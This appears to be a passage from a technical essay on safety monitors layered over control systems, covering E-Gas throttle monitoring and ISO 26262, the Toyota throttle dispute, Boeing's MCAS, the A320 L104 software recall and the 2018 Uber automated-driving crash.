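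The E-Gas guidelines, reproduced on an engineer's blog in *EGAS Architecture Concept*, require the system to test its redundant shut-off paths in every driving cycle, because a broken path could otherwise go unnoticed until the car needed it. They also require the monitoring of the processor to be simple and robust enough that a hard-wired chip could do it.

### Faults that level 2 can miss

During trials, Porsche found that an engine could produce too much torque for more than a minute before level 2 reacted. The cause was traction control, which briefly reduces torque when the driven wheels spin. In the older design, the fault counter reset to zero whenever the torque fell below the limit. If traction control cuts the torque for two checks in every ten, the counter climbs to eight and resets, so it never reaches 12.

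Gruenter's remedy is to subtract one for each acceptable reading instead of restarting the count. The counter then climbs to eight, falls to six, and reaches 12 at the sixteenth check, after 640 milliseconds. In Porsche's trials, the new method took 700 to 800 milliseconds. Traction control and the monitor had both met their specifications, but traction control had kept the monitor from detecting a faulty function in level 1, where traction control also runs.

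Other computers in the car can also send the throttle unit faulty torque requests. Mauser and Thurner divided a throttle system into 40 blocks with 72 ways of failing and calculated that far fewer than 1 per cent of single faults would make the engine run away. The largest share of the remaining risk came from faulty torque requests that arrived over the car's data network, for example from the automatic gearbox. The throttle unit cannot detect that such a request is faulty, because a request for 200 Nm has the same form whether the computer sending it is working or broken. Mauser and Thurner concluded that these signals were safety-critical, although they belonged to comfort functions.

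The E-Gas guidelines require the computer that requests torque to make sure that the request is right. The engine unit checks only that the message is intact and up to date. When cruise control is active, for example, the driver's foot is off the pedal, so level 2 has to accept the cruise control's request as a reason for torque, and the strict requirement moves to the computer that sent it.

### Splitting an ASIL

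If either of two components could meet a strict safety requirement alone, ISO 26262 lets the developer assign the requirement to both and lower the grade for one or both. The standard calls this ASIL decomposition. An ASIL D requirement may become D plus QM, C plus A, or B plus B. Engineers can remember the permitted splits by counting QM as 0, A as 1 and so on up to D as 4, because the two grades must add up to the original.

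An ASIL B requirement can therefore be split into A plus A, as in Drenkhahn's example, or into B plus QM (ordinary quality management). The second split suits E-Gas well because only level 2, which is small, must meet the full B requirement, while the large body of engine software in level 1 needs only QM.

The sums are only a bookkeeping rule. *ASIL Decomposition* (2013), written by people who helped develop the standard, stresses that the method deals with systematic failures, which come from mistakes in requirements, design or code. Hardware can also fail at random, as when a memory cell flips, and decomposition does not relax the requirements for such failures. According to the paper, companies have applied the method in ways that do not always fit its intent.

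The developer must also show that the two components are sufficiently independent. If they are not, both requirements keep the original ASIL, according to *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019). A developer who planned for two components at ASIL B but cannot show independence must develop both to ASIL D, which is more work than developing one.

### Freedom from interference

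Two components are not independent if one's failure can cause the other's, which is called a cascade, or if a common cause can disable both. Freedom from interference means there are no cascades. Software components of different safety grades need at least freedom from interference to share a processor, and ISO 26262 divides interference into memory, timing and communication.

Level 1 must not overwrite the data that level 2 uses. A memory protection unit, a circuit in the processor, can block any program from writing outside its own region of memory. Developers can also store critical values twice in different encodings, so that a corrupted copy no longer matches the other.

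An endless loop in level 1 could keep level 2 from running. The usual defence is a watchdog, a timer with its own clock that resets the processor unless the software signals it within a set window. A further check confirms that the software's tasks ran in the right order.

Messages between components can be lost, delayed, repeated or altered. The sender adds a counter and a checksum to each message, and the receiver treats the data as invalid if nothing new arrives in time.

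These measures, including memory protection, do not guard against a common cause such as a misread specification. If one engineer misunderstands the pedal signal and writes both torque calculations, both levels will calculate the same wrong torque. E-Gas therefore calls for independent development of level 2. The Knight and Leveson experiment suggests that separate authors are not enough. The simplicity of level 2 probably helps more, because it has to find only an upper limit.

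### Components developed before the car

A chip maker sells one microcontroller to many customers and cannot know the hazards of each vehicle, so ISO 26262 lets it develop the chip as a safety element out of context. The chip maker assumes what the vehicle will require, develops the chip to a matching ASIL, and lists the assumptions in a safety manual. The buyer must later confirm that the assumptions hold in the actual vehicle. If one does not, the chip or the design around it has to change. This resembles a technical standard order in aviation, except that no authority takes part.

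A safety manual from Texas Instruments places levels 1 and 2 of E-Gas on two different processing units inside one chip and level 3 outside the chip, but leaves the exact implementation to the buyer's system designer. Another Texas Instruments manual (2023) recommends E-Gas for uses other than engines if it suits the new application's diagnostics, environment and time limits.

The time limit is easy to get wrong. Suppose a supplier assumed a car could tolerate excess torque for 500 milliseconds. A buyer then puts the component in an electric car with a powerful motor, where the limit from the hazard analysis is only 200 milliseconds. The monitor would work as its manual describes but react too late for that car.

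### What a change to level 1 requires

Suppose a carmaker improves cold-weather fuel injection, and the engine still delivers the same torque for each pedal position. The developers test the new level 1 software under ordinary quality management. The level 2 and 3 code does not change, and most of the evidence for it remains valid. The carmaker does not have to repeat the ASIL B reviews and tests for the monitor or perform them for the injection software.

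The carmaker still has to analyse the effects of the change. The new code must stay within its own memory and leave enough processor time for level 2 to run every 40 milliseconds. The sensor values that level 2 uses must keep the same meaning. It should also look for new short dips in torque, since the traction control problem would have appeared without any change to the monitor. UN rules on software updates add further requirements in the countries that apply them.

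Adding a sport mode, by contrast, means changing level 2 as well, with the full rigour of ASIL B. If the new mode delivers 120 Nm at a pedal position that used to give 80 Nm, it exceeds the existing level 2 limit of 110 Nm, and the monitor would cut the power whenever the driver used it. The carmaker could instead widen the margin from 30 to 50 Nm, but the monitor would then miss larger errors in normal driving too. E-Gas therefore saves work mainly when the carmaker changes how the engine produces torque, and saves little when it changes how much torque the driver can get.

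### The Toyota dispute

In 2009 and 2010 Toyota recalled millions of cars because floor mats could trap the accelerator pedal or the pedal could stick. Some drivers and safety advocates also suspected the electronic throttle, and NHTSA asked NASA to investigate. Thirty NASA engineers spent ten months investigating and examined more than 280,000 lines of software, according to Tech Briefs' *CodeSonar, Coverity Prevent, and Uno software*.

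In February 2011, the U.S. Department of Transportation announced that NASA had found no evidence that an electronic malfunction caused large unintended accelerations, and that the only known causes were still the trapped and sticking pedals. The lawyer Emison (2011) quotes a passage in which the investigators wrote that no realistic amount of analysis or testing could rule out an electronic cause in such a complex system, and that the absence of proof "does not vindicate the system". Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a consultancy critical of the inquiry, objected that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for outside experts to determine how it and NASA had reached their conclusions.

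The software was examined more closely in court. In September 2007, Jean Bookout's 2005 Toyota Camry sped off a highway exit in Oklahoma and crashed, injuring her and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Michael Barr was the plaintiffs' software expert in Bookout v. Toyota, and his firm, Barr Group, said its team spent about 18 months with Toyota's source code. He testified in October 2013 that the software had defects that could open the throttle and disable the protection against an open throttle.

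His argument concerned a program, known in court only as Task X, that both calculated the throttle angle and triggered fail-safe reactions. Drenkhahn lists the steps of the suspected failure. Functions that call themselves use up the stack, the memory for temporary data, and the overflow damages the operating system's record of which tasks should run. Task X stops, and the throttle stays where it was. The watchdog should detect this, but an interrupt routine that runs even when Task X has stopped keeps resetting the watchdog. In E-Gas terms, a single memory fault has disabled both levels 1 and 2, and the timing check has failed to detect it.

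The Camry also had a separate monitor chip. If the driver pressed or released the brake after Task X had died, the chip would detect a mismatch after about 200 milliseconds and force the throttle to idle, then stall the engine about three seconds later. This account comes from a 2016 article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, whose author had not seen the source code. The check reacted to a change in the brake signal, so it did not protect a driver who was already pressing the brake and kept pressing it. In one of the expert's tests, the driver had been pressing both pedals for 20 seconds when Task X was stopped, and the throttle would not close until the brake was released. The same article argues that the test does not fit the crash, because the expert had assumed that Bookout did not press the wrong pedal.

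Toyota denied that its electronics were to blame, and its lawyers argued that Bookout had pressed the accelerator instead of the brake. The plaintiffs relied partly on 150 feet of skid marks, which they took to mean that she had braked against an open throttle (Koopman, 2014). Koopman had testified for them that the safety architecture was defective. The jury found against Toyota and awarded $3 million in compensation. Toyota said it disagreed with the verdict, and settled before the jury could decide on punitive damages. The $1.2 billion penalty it accepted from the US government in 2014 was for misleading the public about floor mats and sticking pedals, and involved no finding about the software.

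In a federal case over another Camry crash, the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California admitted many expert opinions from both sides, at least in part (*Unintended Acceleration Marketing, Sales Practices, & Products Liability Litigation*, 2013). It excluded testimony about a specific "full-throttle bug" in the software because the expert could have tested the theory and had not.

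NASA's result and Barr's testimony are easier to reconcile than the dispute suggests. NASA looked for evidence that electronics had caused real accelerations and found none. Barr described what would follow if Task X died, but nobody could show that it had died in Bookout's car. The verdict does not establish that it did, since a civil jury needs only to find a cause more likely than not. Whether the protection was independent does not depend on what caused one crash, and putting the throttle calculation and its protection in one task makes a claim of independence very hard to support. The monitor chip was separate, but its coverage was too narrow to make up for this. Its check also depended on the driver moving her foot when she had every reason to keep it on the brake.

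### The standing of ISO 26262

The first edition of ISO 26262 appeared in 2011, so Toyota could not have applied it to a 2005 Camry. The standard remains voluntary in the United States. The federal rule on accelerator controls, set out in NHTSA's *Motor vehicle safety standards*, requires a light vehicle's throttle to return to idle within one second. NHTSA originally wrote the rule for mechanical linkages. In 2012 it proposed to extend the tests explicitly to electronic throttles and to require a brake override, which reduces engine power when the driver presses both pedals, but it withdrew the proposal in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Accelerator Control Systems* (2019). *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Accelerator Control System* (Van Eikema Hommes, Becker and Najm, 2018), a government research study, used ISO 26262 and a related method to derive 204 safety requirements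 for a diesel throttle system, but these do not bind carmakers.

Under the standard, developers must write a safety case. The higher ASILs also require a functional safety assessment, and the assessor must be more independent of the developers as the ASIL rises, according to the *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical industry association. Even for ASIL D, the assessor may work for the same company, but must not report to the department that releases the product. Many companies hire an outside firm anyway. Its certificate is a private opinion and does not give permission to sell a car.

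Courts give companies a stronger reason to comply with ISO 26262. Drenkhahn told his students that the standard counts as the state of the art and that developers must consider it because of product liability. A manufacturer that ignored it would have to explain to a court why its own method was as good.

For type approval in Europe, UN regulations on brakes and steering require the manufacturer to document the safety concept of complex electronic controls, which the approval authority or its technical service reviews. Manufacturers commonly use an ISO 26262 safety case to supply much of this material. The authority approves the braking or steering system but does not separately approve the ASIL split inside it.

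Even a good safety case under ISO 26262 covers only malfunctions. The part of the standard with the rules for decomposition, ISO (2018), expressly excludes nominal performance, meaning how well a system does its job when nothing is broken. This matters little for a throttle, since the right torque is easy to define. But a learned driving function can misjudge a scene even when every component works, and carmakers need other standards to address such errors.

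## Boeing 737 MAX and Airbus A320: changing the protective function itself

When a carmaker adds a sport mode and has to rewrite the torque monitor, its own engineers decide how much of the old safety evidence is still valid. In aviation, written rules govern that decision and an authority can reject it. These rules work well for changes to the decision layer, but they worked less well on two airliners whose manufacturers changed the protective function itself. On the Boeing 737 MAX, a new function pushed the nose down against the pilots' inputs. On the Airbus A320, an update meant to extend the flight protections seems to have made a flight-control computer vulnerable to radiation.

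### Which evidence survives a change

American rules classify design changes as minor or major. A minor change has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability, operating characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. A manufacturer can approve a minor change by a method the FAA has already accepted, without first sending it any data. Any other change is major, and the manufacturer must give the FAA data showing that the changed aircraft still meets the rules.

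Europe also classifies changes as major or minor. If a software failure could have serious effects, European guidance normally treats any change to the executable code of a level A or B program as major, unless the change only adjusts a value within a range that earlier tests covered. A one-line correction to flight-control software is therefore usually a major change.

The developer carries out a change impact analysis to find out how much work to repeat. Engineers trace the changed requirement through the design, code and tests. They check whether the new version needs more memory or processor time, whether data takes a different path through the program, and whether the compiler has changed. They repeat the reviews and tests for everything the trace reaches, at the original level of rigour, and reuse the remaining evidence.

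The trace stays short only if faults cannot spread between programs. Suppose an autopilot and a flight limiter share one processor. Partitioning gives each a fixed area of memory and a fixed slot of time, say 10 milliseconds in every 40 for the limiter and 25 for the autopilot. If a new version of the autopilot gets stuck in a loop, the operating system stops it at the end of its slot, and the limiter still runs on time. Under DO-178, the software that enforces the partitions must meet the strictest level required of any program it protects. If the developer cannot show that the partitions hold, every program on the processor must meet that level. Partitioning does not stop a wrong value that arrives through an agreed channel, such as the faulty torque requests that an electronic throttle has to accept.

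Developers can also carry evidence from one aircraft to another. Under the FAA's guidance on reusable software, a supplier can have a component such as an operating system assessed during its first aircraft or equipment project and receive a letter of acceptance. The letter records which DO-178 objectives the component meets fully and which only in part, but it does not approve the software for any aircraft. The next customer keeps that credit if it uses the component unchanged, at the same or a lower software level, and within the supplier's stated limits. It must still complete the partly met objectives, for instance by measuring timing on its own hardware.

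For the autopilot and the limiter, the consequences of a change look like this:

| Evidence | New autopilot, same limiter | New limiter, same autopilot |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews and tests of the limiter | Remain valid | Repeat for the new code and whatever it affects |
| Reviews and tests of the autopilot | Repeat, at the autopilot's own level | Remain valid |
| Proof that the partitions hold | Remains valid if memory and time slots stay the same | Remains valid on the same condition |
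| Tests of the data the two exchange | Repeat if range, timing or meaning has changed | Repeat if range, timing or meaning has changed |
| Hazard assessment of the limiter | Remains valid if it already allowed for any command | Reopen, including the effects of a false activation |
| Case for the autopilot's lower level | Remains valid if its errors become no more frequent | Reopen, because it depends on the limiter |

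The Changed Product Rule, which applies to the aircraft as a whole, determines which edition of the safety regulations a modified aircraft must meet. In 2019 the FAA convened the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), with members from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, to examine how the 737 MAX had passed certification. The JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) explains that the manufacturer must show compliance only for the areas it changes and the areas those changes affect. The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967, and the MAX had to meet a mixture of rules dating from that year through Boeing's application in 2012.

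### MCAS: the pilots as decision layer

The 737 MAX has larger engines than the model before it. At a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), the engines and their housings tended to push the nose up. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to keep the handling consistent with that of earlier 737s, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). MCAS was a function of the flight control computer that moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down when the angle of attack passed a threshold.

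MCAS had a monitor (the threshold) and a fallback (the nose-down movement), but the decision layer it constrained was a human pilot. MCAS operated only with the autopilot off, so it could not justify a lower DAL for the autopilot. Boeing's safety assessment relied on the pilots to catch MCAS errors.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reviewed the relevant parts of that assessment in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, published in September 2019. Boeing had classified an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic. A major failure makes the aircraft harder to control or adds to the crew's work, and the FAA tolerates it about once per 100,000 flight hours. The ban on single failures applies only to catastrophic outcomes, so the classification also allowed Boeing to have MCAS rely on one angle-of-attack sensor, although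 the aircraft has two.

The "major" classification depended on how pilots would react. Boeing assumed that they would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counter it with the normal controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would immediately relieve any heavy force on the control column by using a switch to reset the stabiliser. If the movement continued, they would follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes cutting power to its motor. Boeing used these assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with FAA guidance.

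Some invented numbers show how much depended on the pilots. Suppose that MCAS activates wrongly once per 100,000 hours and that crews fail to recover in one case out of a hundred:

10⁻⁵ per hour × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁷ per hour

That is a hundred times the limit of 10⁻⁹ for a catastrophic failure. To stay within the limit, crews could fail no more than once in 10,000 cases. Testing a few pilots in a simulator cannot demonstrate a failure rate that low, and airline crews have failed to follow collision avoidance instructions far more often than that.

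### How MCAS grew

Boeing originally designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. In March 2016 it decided to extend the function to low speeds, where the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect. The limit on stabiliser movement per activation rose from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Boeing had pilots re-evaluate the hazard in a simulator and kept the "major" classification.

The limit applied to each activation, not to the total. If a pilot trimmed the nose back up and the angle of attack still read high, MCAS acted again five seconds later. This is reasonable when the aircraft is close to a stall, but if the sensor has failed, the reading may stay high whatever the pilot does, and MCAS keeps pushing the nose down.

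In its simulator tests, Boeing moved the stabiliser at the same rate and for as long as MCAS would have. The pilots could see the trim wheel turning and the nose dropping, and feel the control column getting heavier. The tests did not reproduce the sensor failure itself. On the 737 MAX, a false high reading from the sensor also triggers the stick shaker, a stall warning that rattles the column, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagree.

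On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right. Once the crew had retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds, and the crew trimmed it back up. MCAS later repeated the movement more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew did not fully counter the last few. All 189 people on board died. On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had experienced the same fault, cut power to the stabiliser motor, trimmed by hand and landed safely.

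On 10 March 2019, the left sensor's reading on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees higher than the right sensor's. This crew also cut the power, but the stabiliser was still holding the nose down and they had to keep pulling on the column. The flight data suggest that they had restored the power by about half a minute before impact. MCAS then activated again, and the crash killed all 157 people on board.

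The three crews responded in different ways, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. The NTSB, which did not judge the pilots' conduct, criticised the FAA guidance behind those assumptions for not adequately accounting for how several simultaneous alerts affect a crew.

### What the change rules left out

The JATR found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the Changed Product Rule. Boeing presented each change separately, along with the areas that change affected, and the certification documents contained no evaluation of MCAS as one complete function. The angle-of-attack sensors fell outside the reassessment because they were the same as on the previous 737 and MCAS did not affect them, even though they affected MCAS. Members of the panel therefore recommended that the FAA extend its reviews to "areas affecting a change".

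Other findings concerned the growth of MCAS. Boeing had not consistently updated the hazard and safety assessments as the design changed. Although MCAS was a significant new function, no one had marked it for special scrutiny of how crews would deal with it. A description of MCAS was removed from the draft crew manual during certification, so the FAA board that assessed pilot training did not fully understand the function. The FAA had delegated much of the approval work to Boeing employees acting on its behalf, and knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans to certify it were adequate.

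Better compliance with the existing rule would still have left the old sensors out of the review. Up-to-date safety assessments might have brought them in, because an engineer who reconsidered a false activation at 2.5 degrees would have had to ask what could cause it.

By September 2019, Boeing was changing MCAS to use both angle-of-attack sensors (air101, 2019). In the version the FAA approved in November 2020, MCAS switches off for the rest of the flight if the two readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and the pilot can always overcome it with the control column alone. Two sensors can reveal a disagreement but not which one is wrong, so the aircraft now loses MCAS if one fails. That is acceptable because a pilot can fly the aircraft safely without it. American airlines could not carry passengers on the 737 MAX for 20 months,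 and the FAA set up a separate board of experts to evaluate the redesign.

### The A320's flight limits and the L104 update

On an A320, two elevator aileron computers (ELACs) take commands from the pilots and the autopilot and move the elevators, which pitch the nose up or down, and the ailerons, which roll the aircraft. The same computers enforce flight limits. In normal operation, if a pilot pulls the sidestick all the way back, they hold the aircraft at the highest safe angle of attack instead of letting it stall. Switching off a faulty limiter is harder on an A320 than disabling MCAS, because the aircraft needs a computer to move its elevators.

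After certain failures, the A320's flight control computers switch from "normal law" to "alternate law", a mode with fewer protections. Originally, that mode did not limit how far a pilot could raise the nose. A crew already dealing with a failure could pull up too steeply, lose speed and approach a stall.

Software standard L104 was meant to close this gap. According to Airbus' *Digest of available enhancements* (2024), it added a limit on nose-up pitch in alternate law when the flaps are retracted. It also kept the flight limits working if the aircraft lost both yaw dampers, which suppress side-to-side swinging, or both computers that run them. Smaller changes included a check for abnormally low speed at lift-off and a fix to prevent the loss of both ailerons during take-off.

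According to Airbus' *Further Preventing Loss of Control In-flight*, the new pitch limit sets one maximum angle that a pilot can reach by holding the stick back and another that the aircraft can sustain once the pilot releases it. Both angles vary with altitude. Airbus offered updates of this kind for free and emphasised that airlines could install them quickly. L104 was a change to the safety layer intended to widen its coverage.

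### The upset of 30 October 2025

JetBlue flight 1230, an A320 built in 2005, was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air from Cancún to Newark when its nose dropped without any command. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, and 22 of the 124 people on board suffered minor injuries. The crew diverted to Tampa. These details come from the NTSB's record, reproduced in *Gulf Of America, GM* (NTSB Reports, 2025). Early accounts of a fall of more than 14,000 feet in five minutes probably describe the descent to Tampa. *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?* (Ladkin, 2025) relayed one of these accounts with a caution about its reliability.

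The French investigation bureau's notice, *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, reports that the upset lasted four to five seconds and probably happened while control was switching between the two ELACs. According to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, JetBlue told the FAA that the second ELAC was faulty and that mechanics had replaced it. The autopilot, which is part of the decision layer, stayed on throughout and corrected the descent caused by the error in the safety layer.

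The radiation theory comes from Airbus (2025), which announced on 28 November 2025 that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. Its alert to airlines, *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), reported that the weakness appeared only when one model of the computer, ELAC B, ran the L104 software. Earlier software on the same hardware was unaffected, as was all software for a different model, ELAC E. In the worst case, an elevator could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure.

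The NTSB has not determined the cause. In its preliminary text, it attributes to Airbus a concern that the design of the ELAC software may have contributed, and does not mention radiation. Investigators had the computers examined at the Thales factory in France and sent other components to their manufacturers. Airbus's analysis may well prove correct, but showing that L104 is vulnerable does not establish that a particle strike caused this upset.

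### How a software update can let radiation in

Daniels (2026), an engineer who helped to write the current edition of DO-178, explains how this could happen in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*. A high-energy particle that hits a chip can flip one bit of stored data from 0 to 1 or back. Many satellites use radiation-hardened chips, which are larger and slower, but airliners do not. The main memory in an airliner's computers usually corrects such errors, but the correction does not cover the small memories inside the processor. Aircraft designers rely mainly on redundancy, for example by running the same calculation on three channels and taking a majority vote.

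Software can add a further defence. Daniels and his colleagues kept three copies of all critical data, one with every bit inverted, in the landing gear system of the Airbus A380. Suppose a program stores a limit of 30 degrees this way. In binary, the three copies are 00011110, 00011110 and 11100001. If a particle flips the fourth bit of the first copy, that copy becomes 00001110, or 14 degrees. The other two still give 30, so the program restores the first. A program with only one copy would enforce a limit of 14 degrees.

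An update can therefore make an aircraft vulnerable without any change to its hardware, if the new code stores a critical value without such protection. Airbus has not published the details, but Daniels guesses that L104 introduced a function that the other channel did not cross-check and that lacked enough protection in software.

If Airbus is right about the cause, the A320 and 737 MAX problems both arose when the manufacturer kept existing hardware but introduced new software that depended on it in a dangerous way. MCAS depended on the angle-of-attack sensor, and L104 on the processor and its memory. The evidence that ELAC B tolerated radiation applied only to ELAC B running a particular program. There may also be no single company responsible for the combination of hardware and software. According to Ladkin, Thales, which makes the computer, told Reuters that software outside its responsibility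 supported the function in question.

### The recall and the return to L103+

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which approves the A320's design, issued an emergency directive on the same day as the Airbus alert. EASA's *AD 2025-0268-E* (2025) barred the affected aircraft from carrying passengers after 29 November until mechanics had replaced L104 with the earlier version, L103+. An airline could fly each aircraft up to three times without passengers to reach a place where mechanics could do the work. The FAA followed with its own emergency directive.

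About 6,000 aircraft potentially needed the change. Mechanics could load the old software into the existing computers on some aircraft but had to replace the computers on others. Fewer than 100 aircraft were still waiting when Flying's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* appeared. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimated that about 550 American aircraft might need the change, at three hours' labour and $255 each. The estimate excluded cancelled flights and the price of parts, for which the FAA had no data.

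The work went quickly because L103+ already had approval and supporting evidence. An airline could not have chosen just any older version, because a rollback is safe only if it restores a combination of software and airframe that someone has assessed. New A320s and many older ones have sharklets, the upturned wingtips that save fuel, and depend on software that reduces the load on the wing. Airbus has warned that an ELAC version from before the sharklets lacks this function and would expose the wing to loads that no one has studied. An earlier FAA directive had also required version L97+, which checks the angle-of-attack readings more thoroughly.

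The rollback also removed L104's improvements, so crews on those aircraft again flew without a pitch limit in alternate law. Authorities judged a rare computer fault that could break the aircraft to be worse than a rare crew error that the new limit would have prevented.

On 8 July 2026, EASA replaced the emergency directive with *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026). Airlines may now install later ELAC versions that Airbus has cleared for the aircraft, as well as L103+, but L104 remains prohibited on the affected aircraft. The new directive still describes Airbus's assessment as preliminary and the malfunction as a possible contributing factor. In a separate notice, EASA stated more plainly that a software update had introduced the susceptibility.

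### Cheap updates on one side of the boundary

Restoring the lost protections takes much longer than removing them. The developer of a successor to L104 must write new code for a flight-control computer, which normally counts as a major change in Europe. The developer must also show that the new pitch limit works, that it does not activate when it should not, and that a flipped bit cannot move the elevator. The evidence for L103+ applies only to the unchanged parts.

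A fault in the system that the safety layer constrains has milder consequences. The FAA has also investigated a software glitch in some 737 MAX aircraft that could make the automated flight guidance disengage during an aborted landing, according to CBS News' *FAA investigates software glitch in some Boeing 737 Max jets*. This could surprise the pilots close to the ground, but they can fly the manoeuvre by hand, and the evidence for the aircraft's protective functions remains valid.

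Separate approval therefore makes only the decision layer cheap to update. ASTM F3269 goes furthest in this direction, as it is meant to allow free updates to the function that the safety layer constrains. Changing the safety layer is still expensive, so manufacturers have a reason to leave a working one alone, even when they know how to improve it.

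## The 2018 Uber crash: an emergency brake switched off under automated driving

A company can add a new decision layer above an unchanged safety layer. Uber did this when it turned Volvo XC90 SUVs into automated test cars. Volvo's emergency brake and Uber's driving software did not work well together, so the brake switched off whenever the software was driving. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of these cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

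### The last six seconds

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data. The car was in the right-hand lane of a dry, lit road, and Herzberg was crossing from the left, away from any crosswalk. The car's radar detected her first. The software then classified her mainly from lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

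| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and moving along the left lane |
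| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; plan to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; emergency recognised, braking held back |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Alert sounds; gradual slowdown planned |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Operator takes the steering wheel |

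The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software mispredicted where she was going. It predicted an object's path from the object's earlier positions and a goal that depended on the object's type. For example, it assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would normally continue along that lane. Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the earlier positions. Successive positions, each closer to the car's lane, would have shown that Herzberg was crossing the road, but with only one position the software had no record of her direction. It therefore treated her as stationary or assumed that she would follow the lane she was in.

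The software could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

### A second without braking

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which the car could avoid a collision only by braking harder than 7 m/s² (about 0.7 g) or by increasing its braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the car held back its braking for one second, which Uber called "action suppression". During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could also take over, but received no signal that the second had begun. Uber told investigators it was worried that false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres.

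If the danger remained and braking within the two limits could still prevent a collision, the car then braked as hard as the limits allowed. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually. It never braked hard just to make an unavoidable crash less severe, and the NTSB found that this made testing on public roads riskier.

Uber's limits on braking were a problem as well as the one-second delay. The recorded speeds put the car about 22 metres from Herzberg when the delay began. A rough calculation suggests that if it had started braking then, within Uber's limits, it would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph instead of 39. Uber capped deceleration at 7 m/s² and its rate of increase at 5 m/s³, so full braking would have taken 1.4 seconds to build up, and the impact was only 1.2 seconds away. Uber later raised the second limit to 20 m/s³, which would have reduced the impact speed to a little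 over 20 mph. Uber chose both limits, and police calculated that the car could have braked harder on that road, at an average of 0.92 g (about 9 m/s²).

### The operator as the last check

Uber relied on the operator to handle emergencies. She was supposed to watch the road with her hands hovering above the wheel and her foot above the brake. In the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Fortune (2019) reported that she was watching a video. She looked down again six seconds before the impact, just before the radar first detected Herzberg, looked up about one second before the impact, and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

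The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The contributing causes it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its poor oversight of operators and its failure to deal with automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

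This operator had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. Long periods without trouble make it harder for a human monitor to stay alert, so the monitor's attention depends partly on how well the software performs. Multiplying the software's failure rate by that of a fresh, attentive driver therefore underestimates how often both will fail. An electronic monitor doesn't become less alert during long periods without trouble, which is one reason to use one as well as a person.

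### Why Volvo's brake was off

Volvo had built the car with a suitable monitor, City Safety, which used a radar and a camera to detect vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and large animals. It warned the driver of an imminent collision and braked if the driver did not respond. It could avoid or soften a collision with a pedestrian at speeds up to 43 mph.

City Safety worked normally when a person drove the car and switched off automatically when Uber's software took over. Volvo had given Uber the access it needed to arrange this. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* gives two reasons, which both companies supplied:

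- Uber's added radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's, so either system was likely to misread the other's signals.
- Volvo had not designed the brake module to choose between commands if City Safety and Uber's software both ordered it to brake.

Uber had earlier described its aim as reducing "the potential for erratic vehicle behavior", as Automotive Fleet reported from the NTSB's preliminary findings.

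The radar problem is the same kind of interference that can affect a throttle monitor, but it happens by radio instead of through shared memory. Volvo's evidence for City Safety came from a car without the eight extra radars.

Uber did not need a regulator's permission to switch off the car's automatic emergency braking, because federal safety standards did not yet require it. Uber told investigators that every system required by those standards had stayed on.

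### Volvo's twenty simulations

After the crash, Volvo simulated what City Safety would have done. Its engineers used video from the car to create 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, with different walking speeds and crossing angles. In the simulation, the system detected her at 50 metres, warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began braking 1.4 seconds before impact. Even with no response from the driver, the car avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

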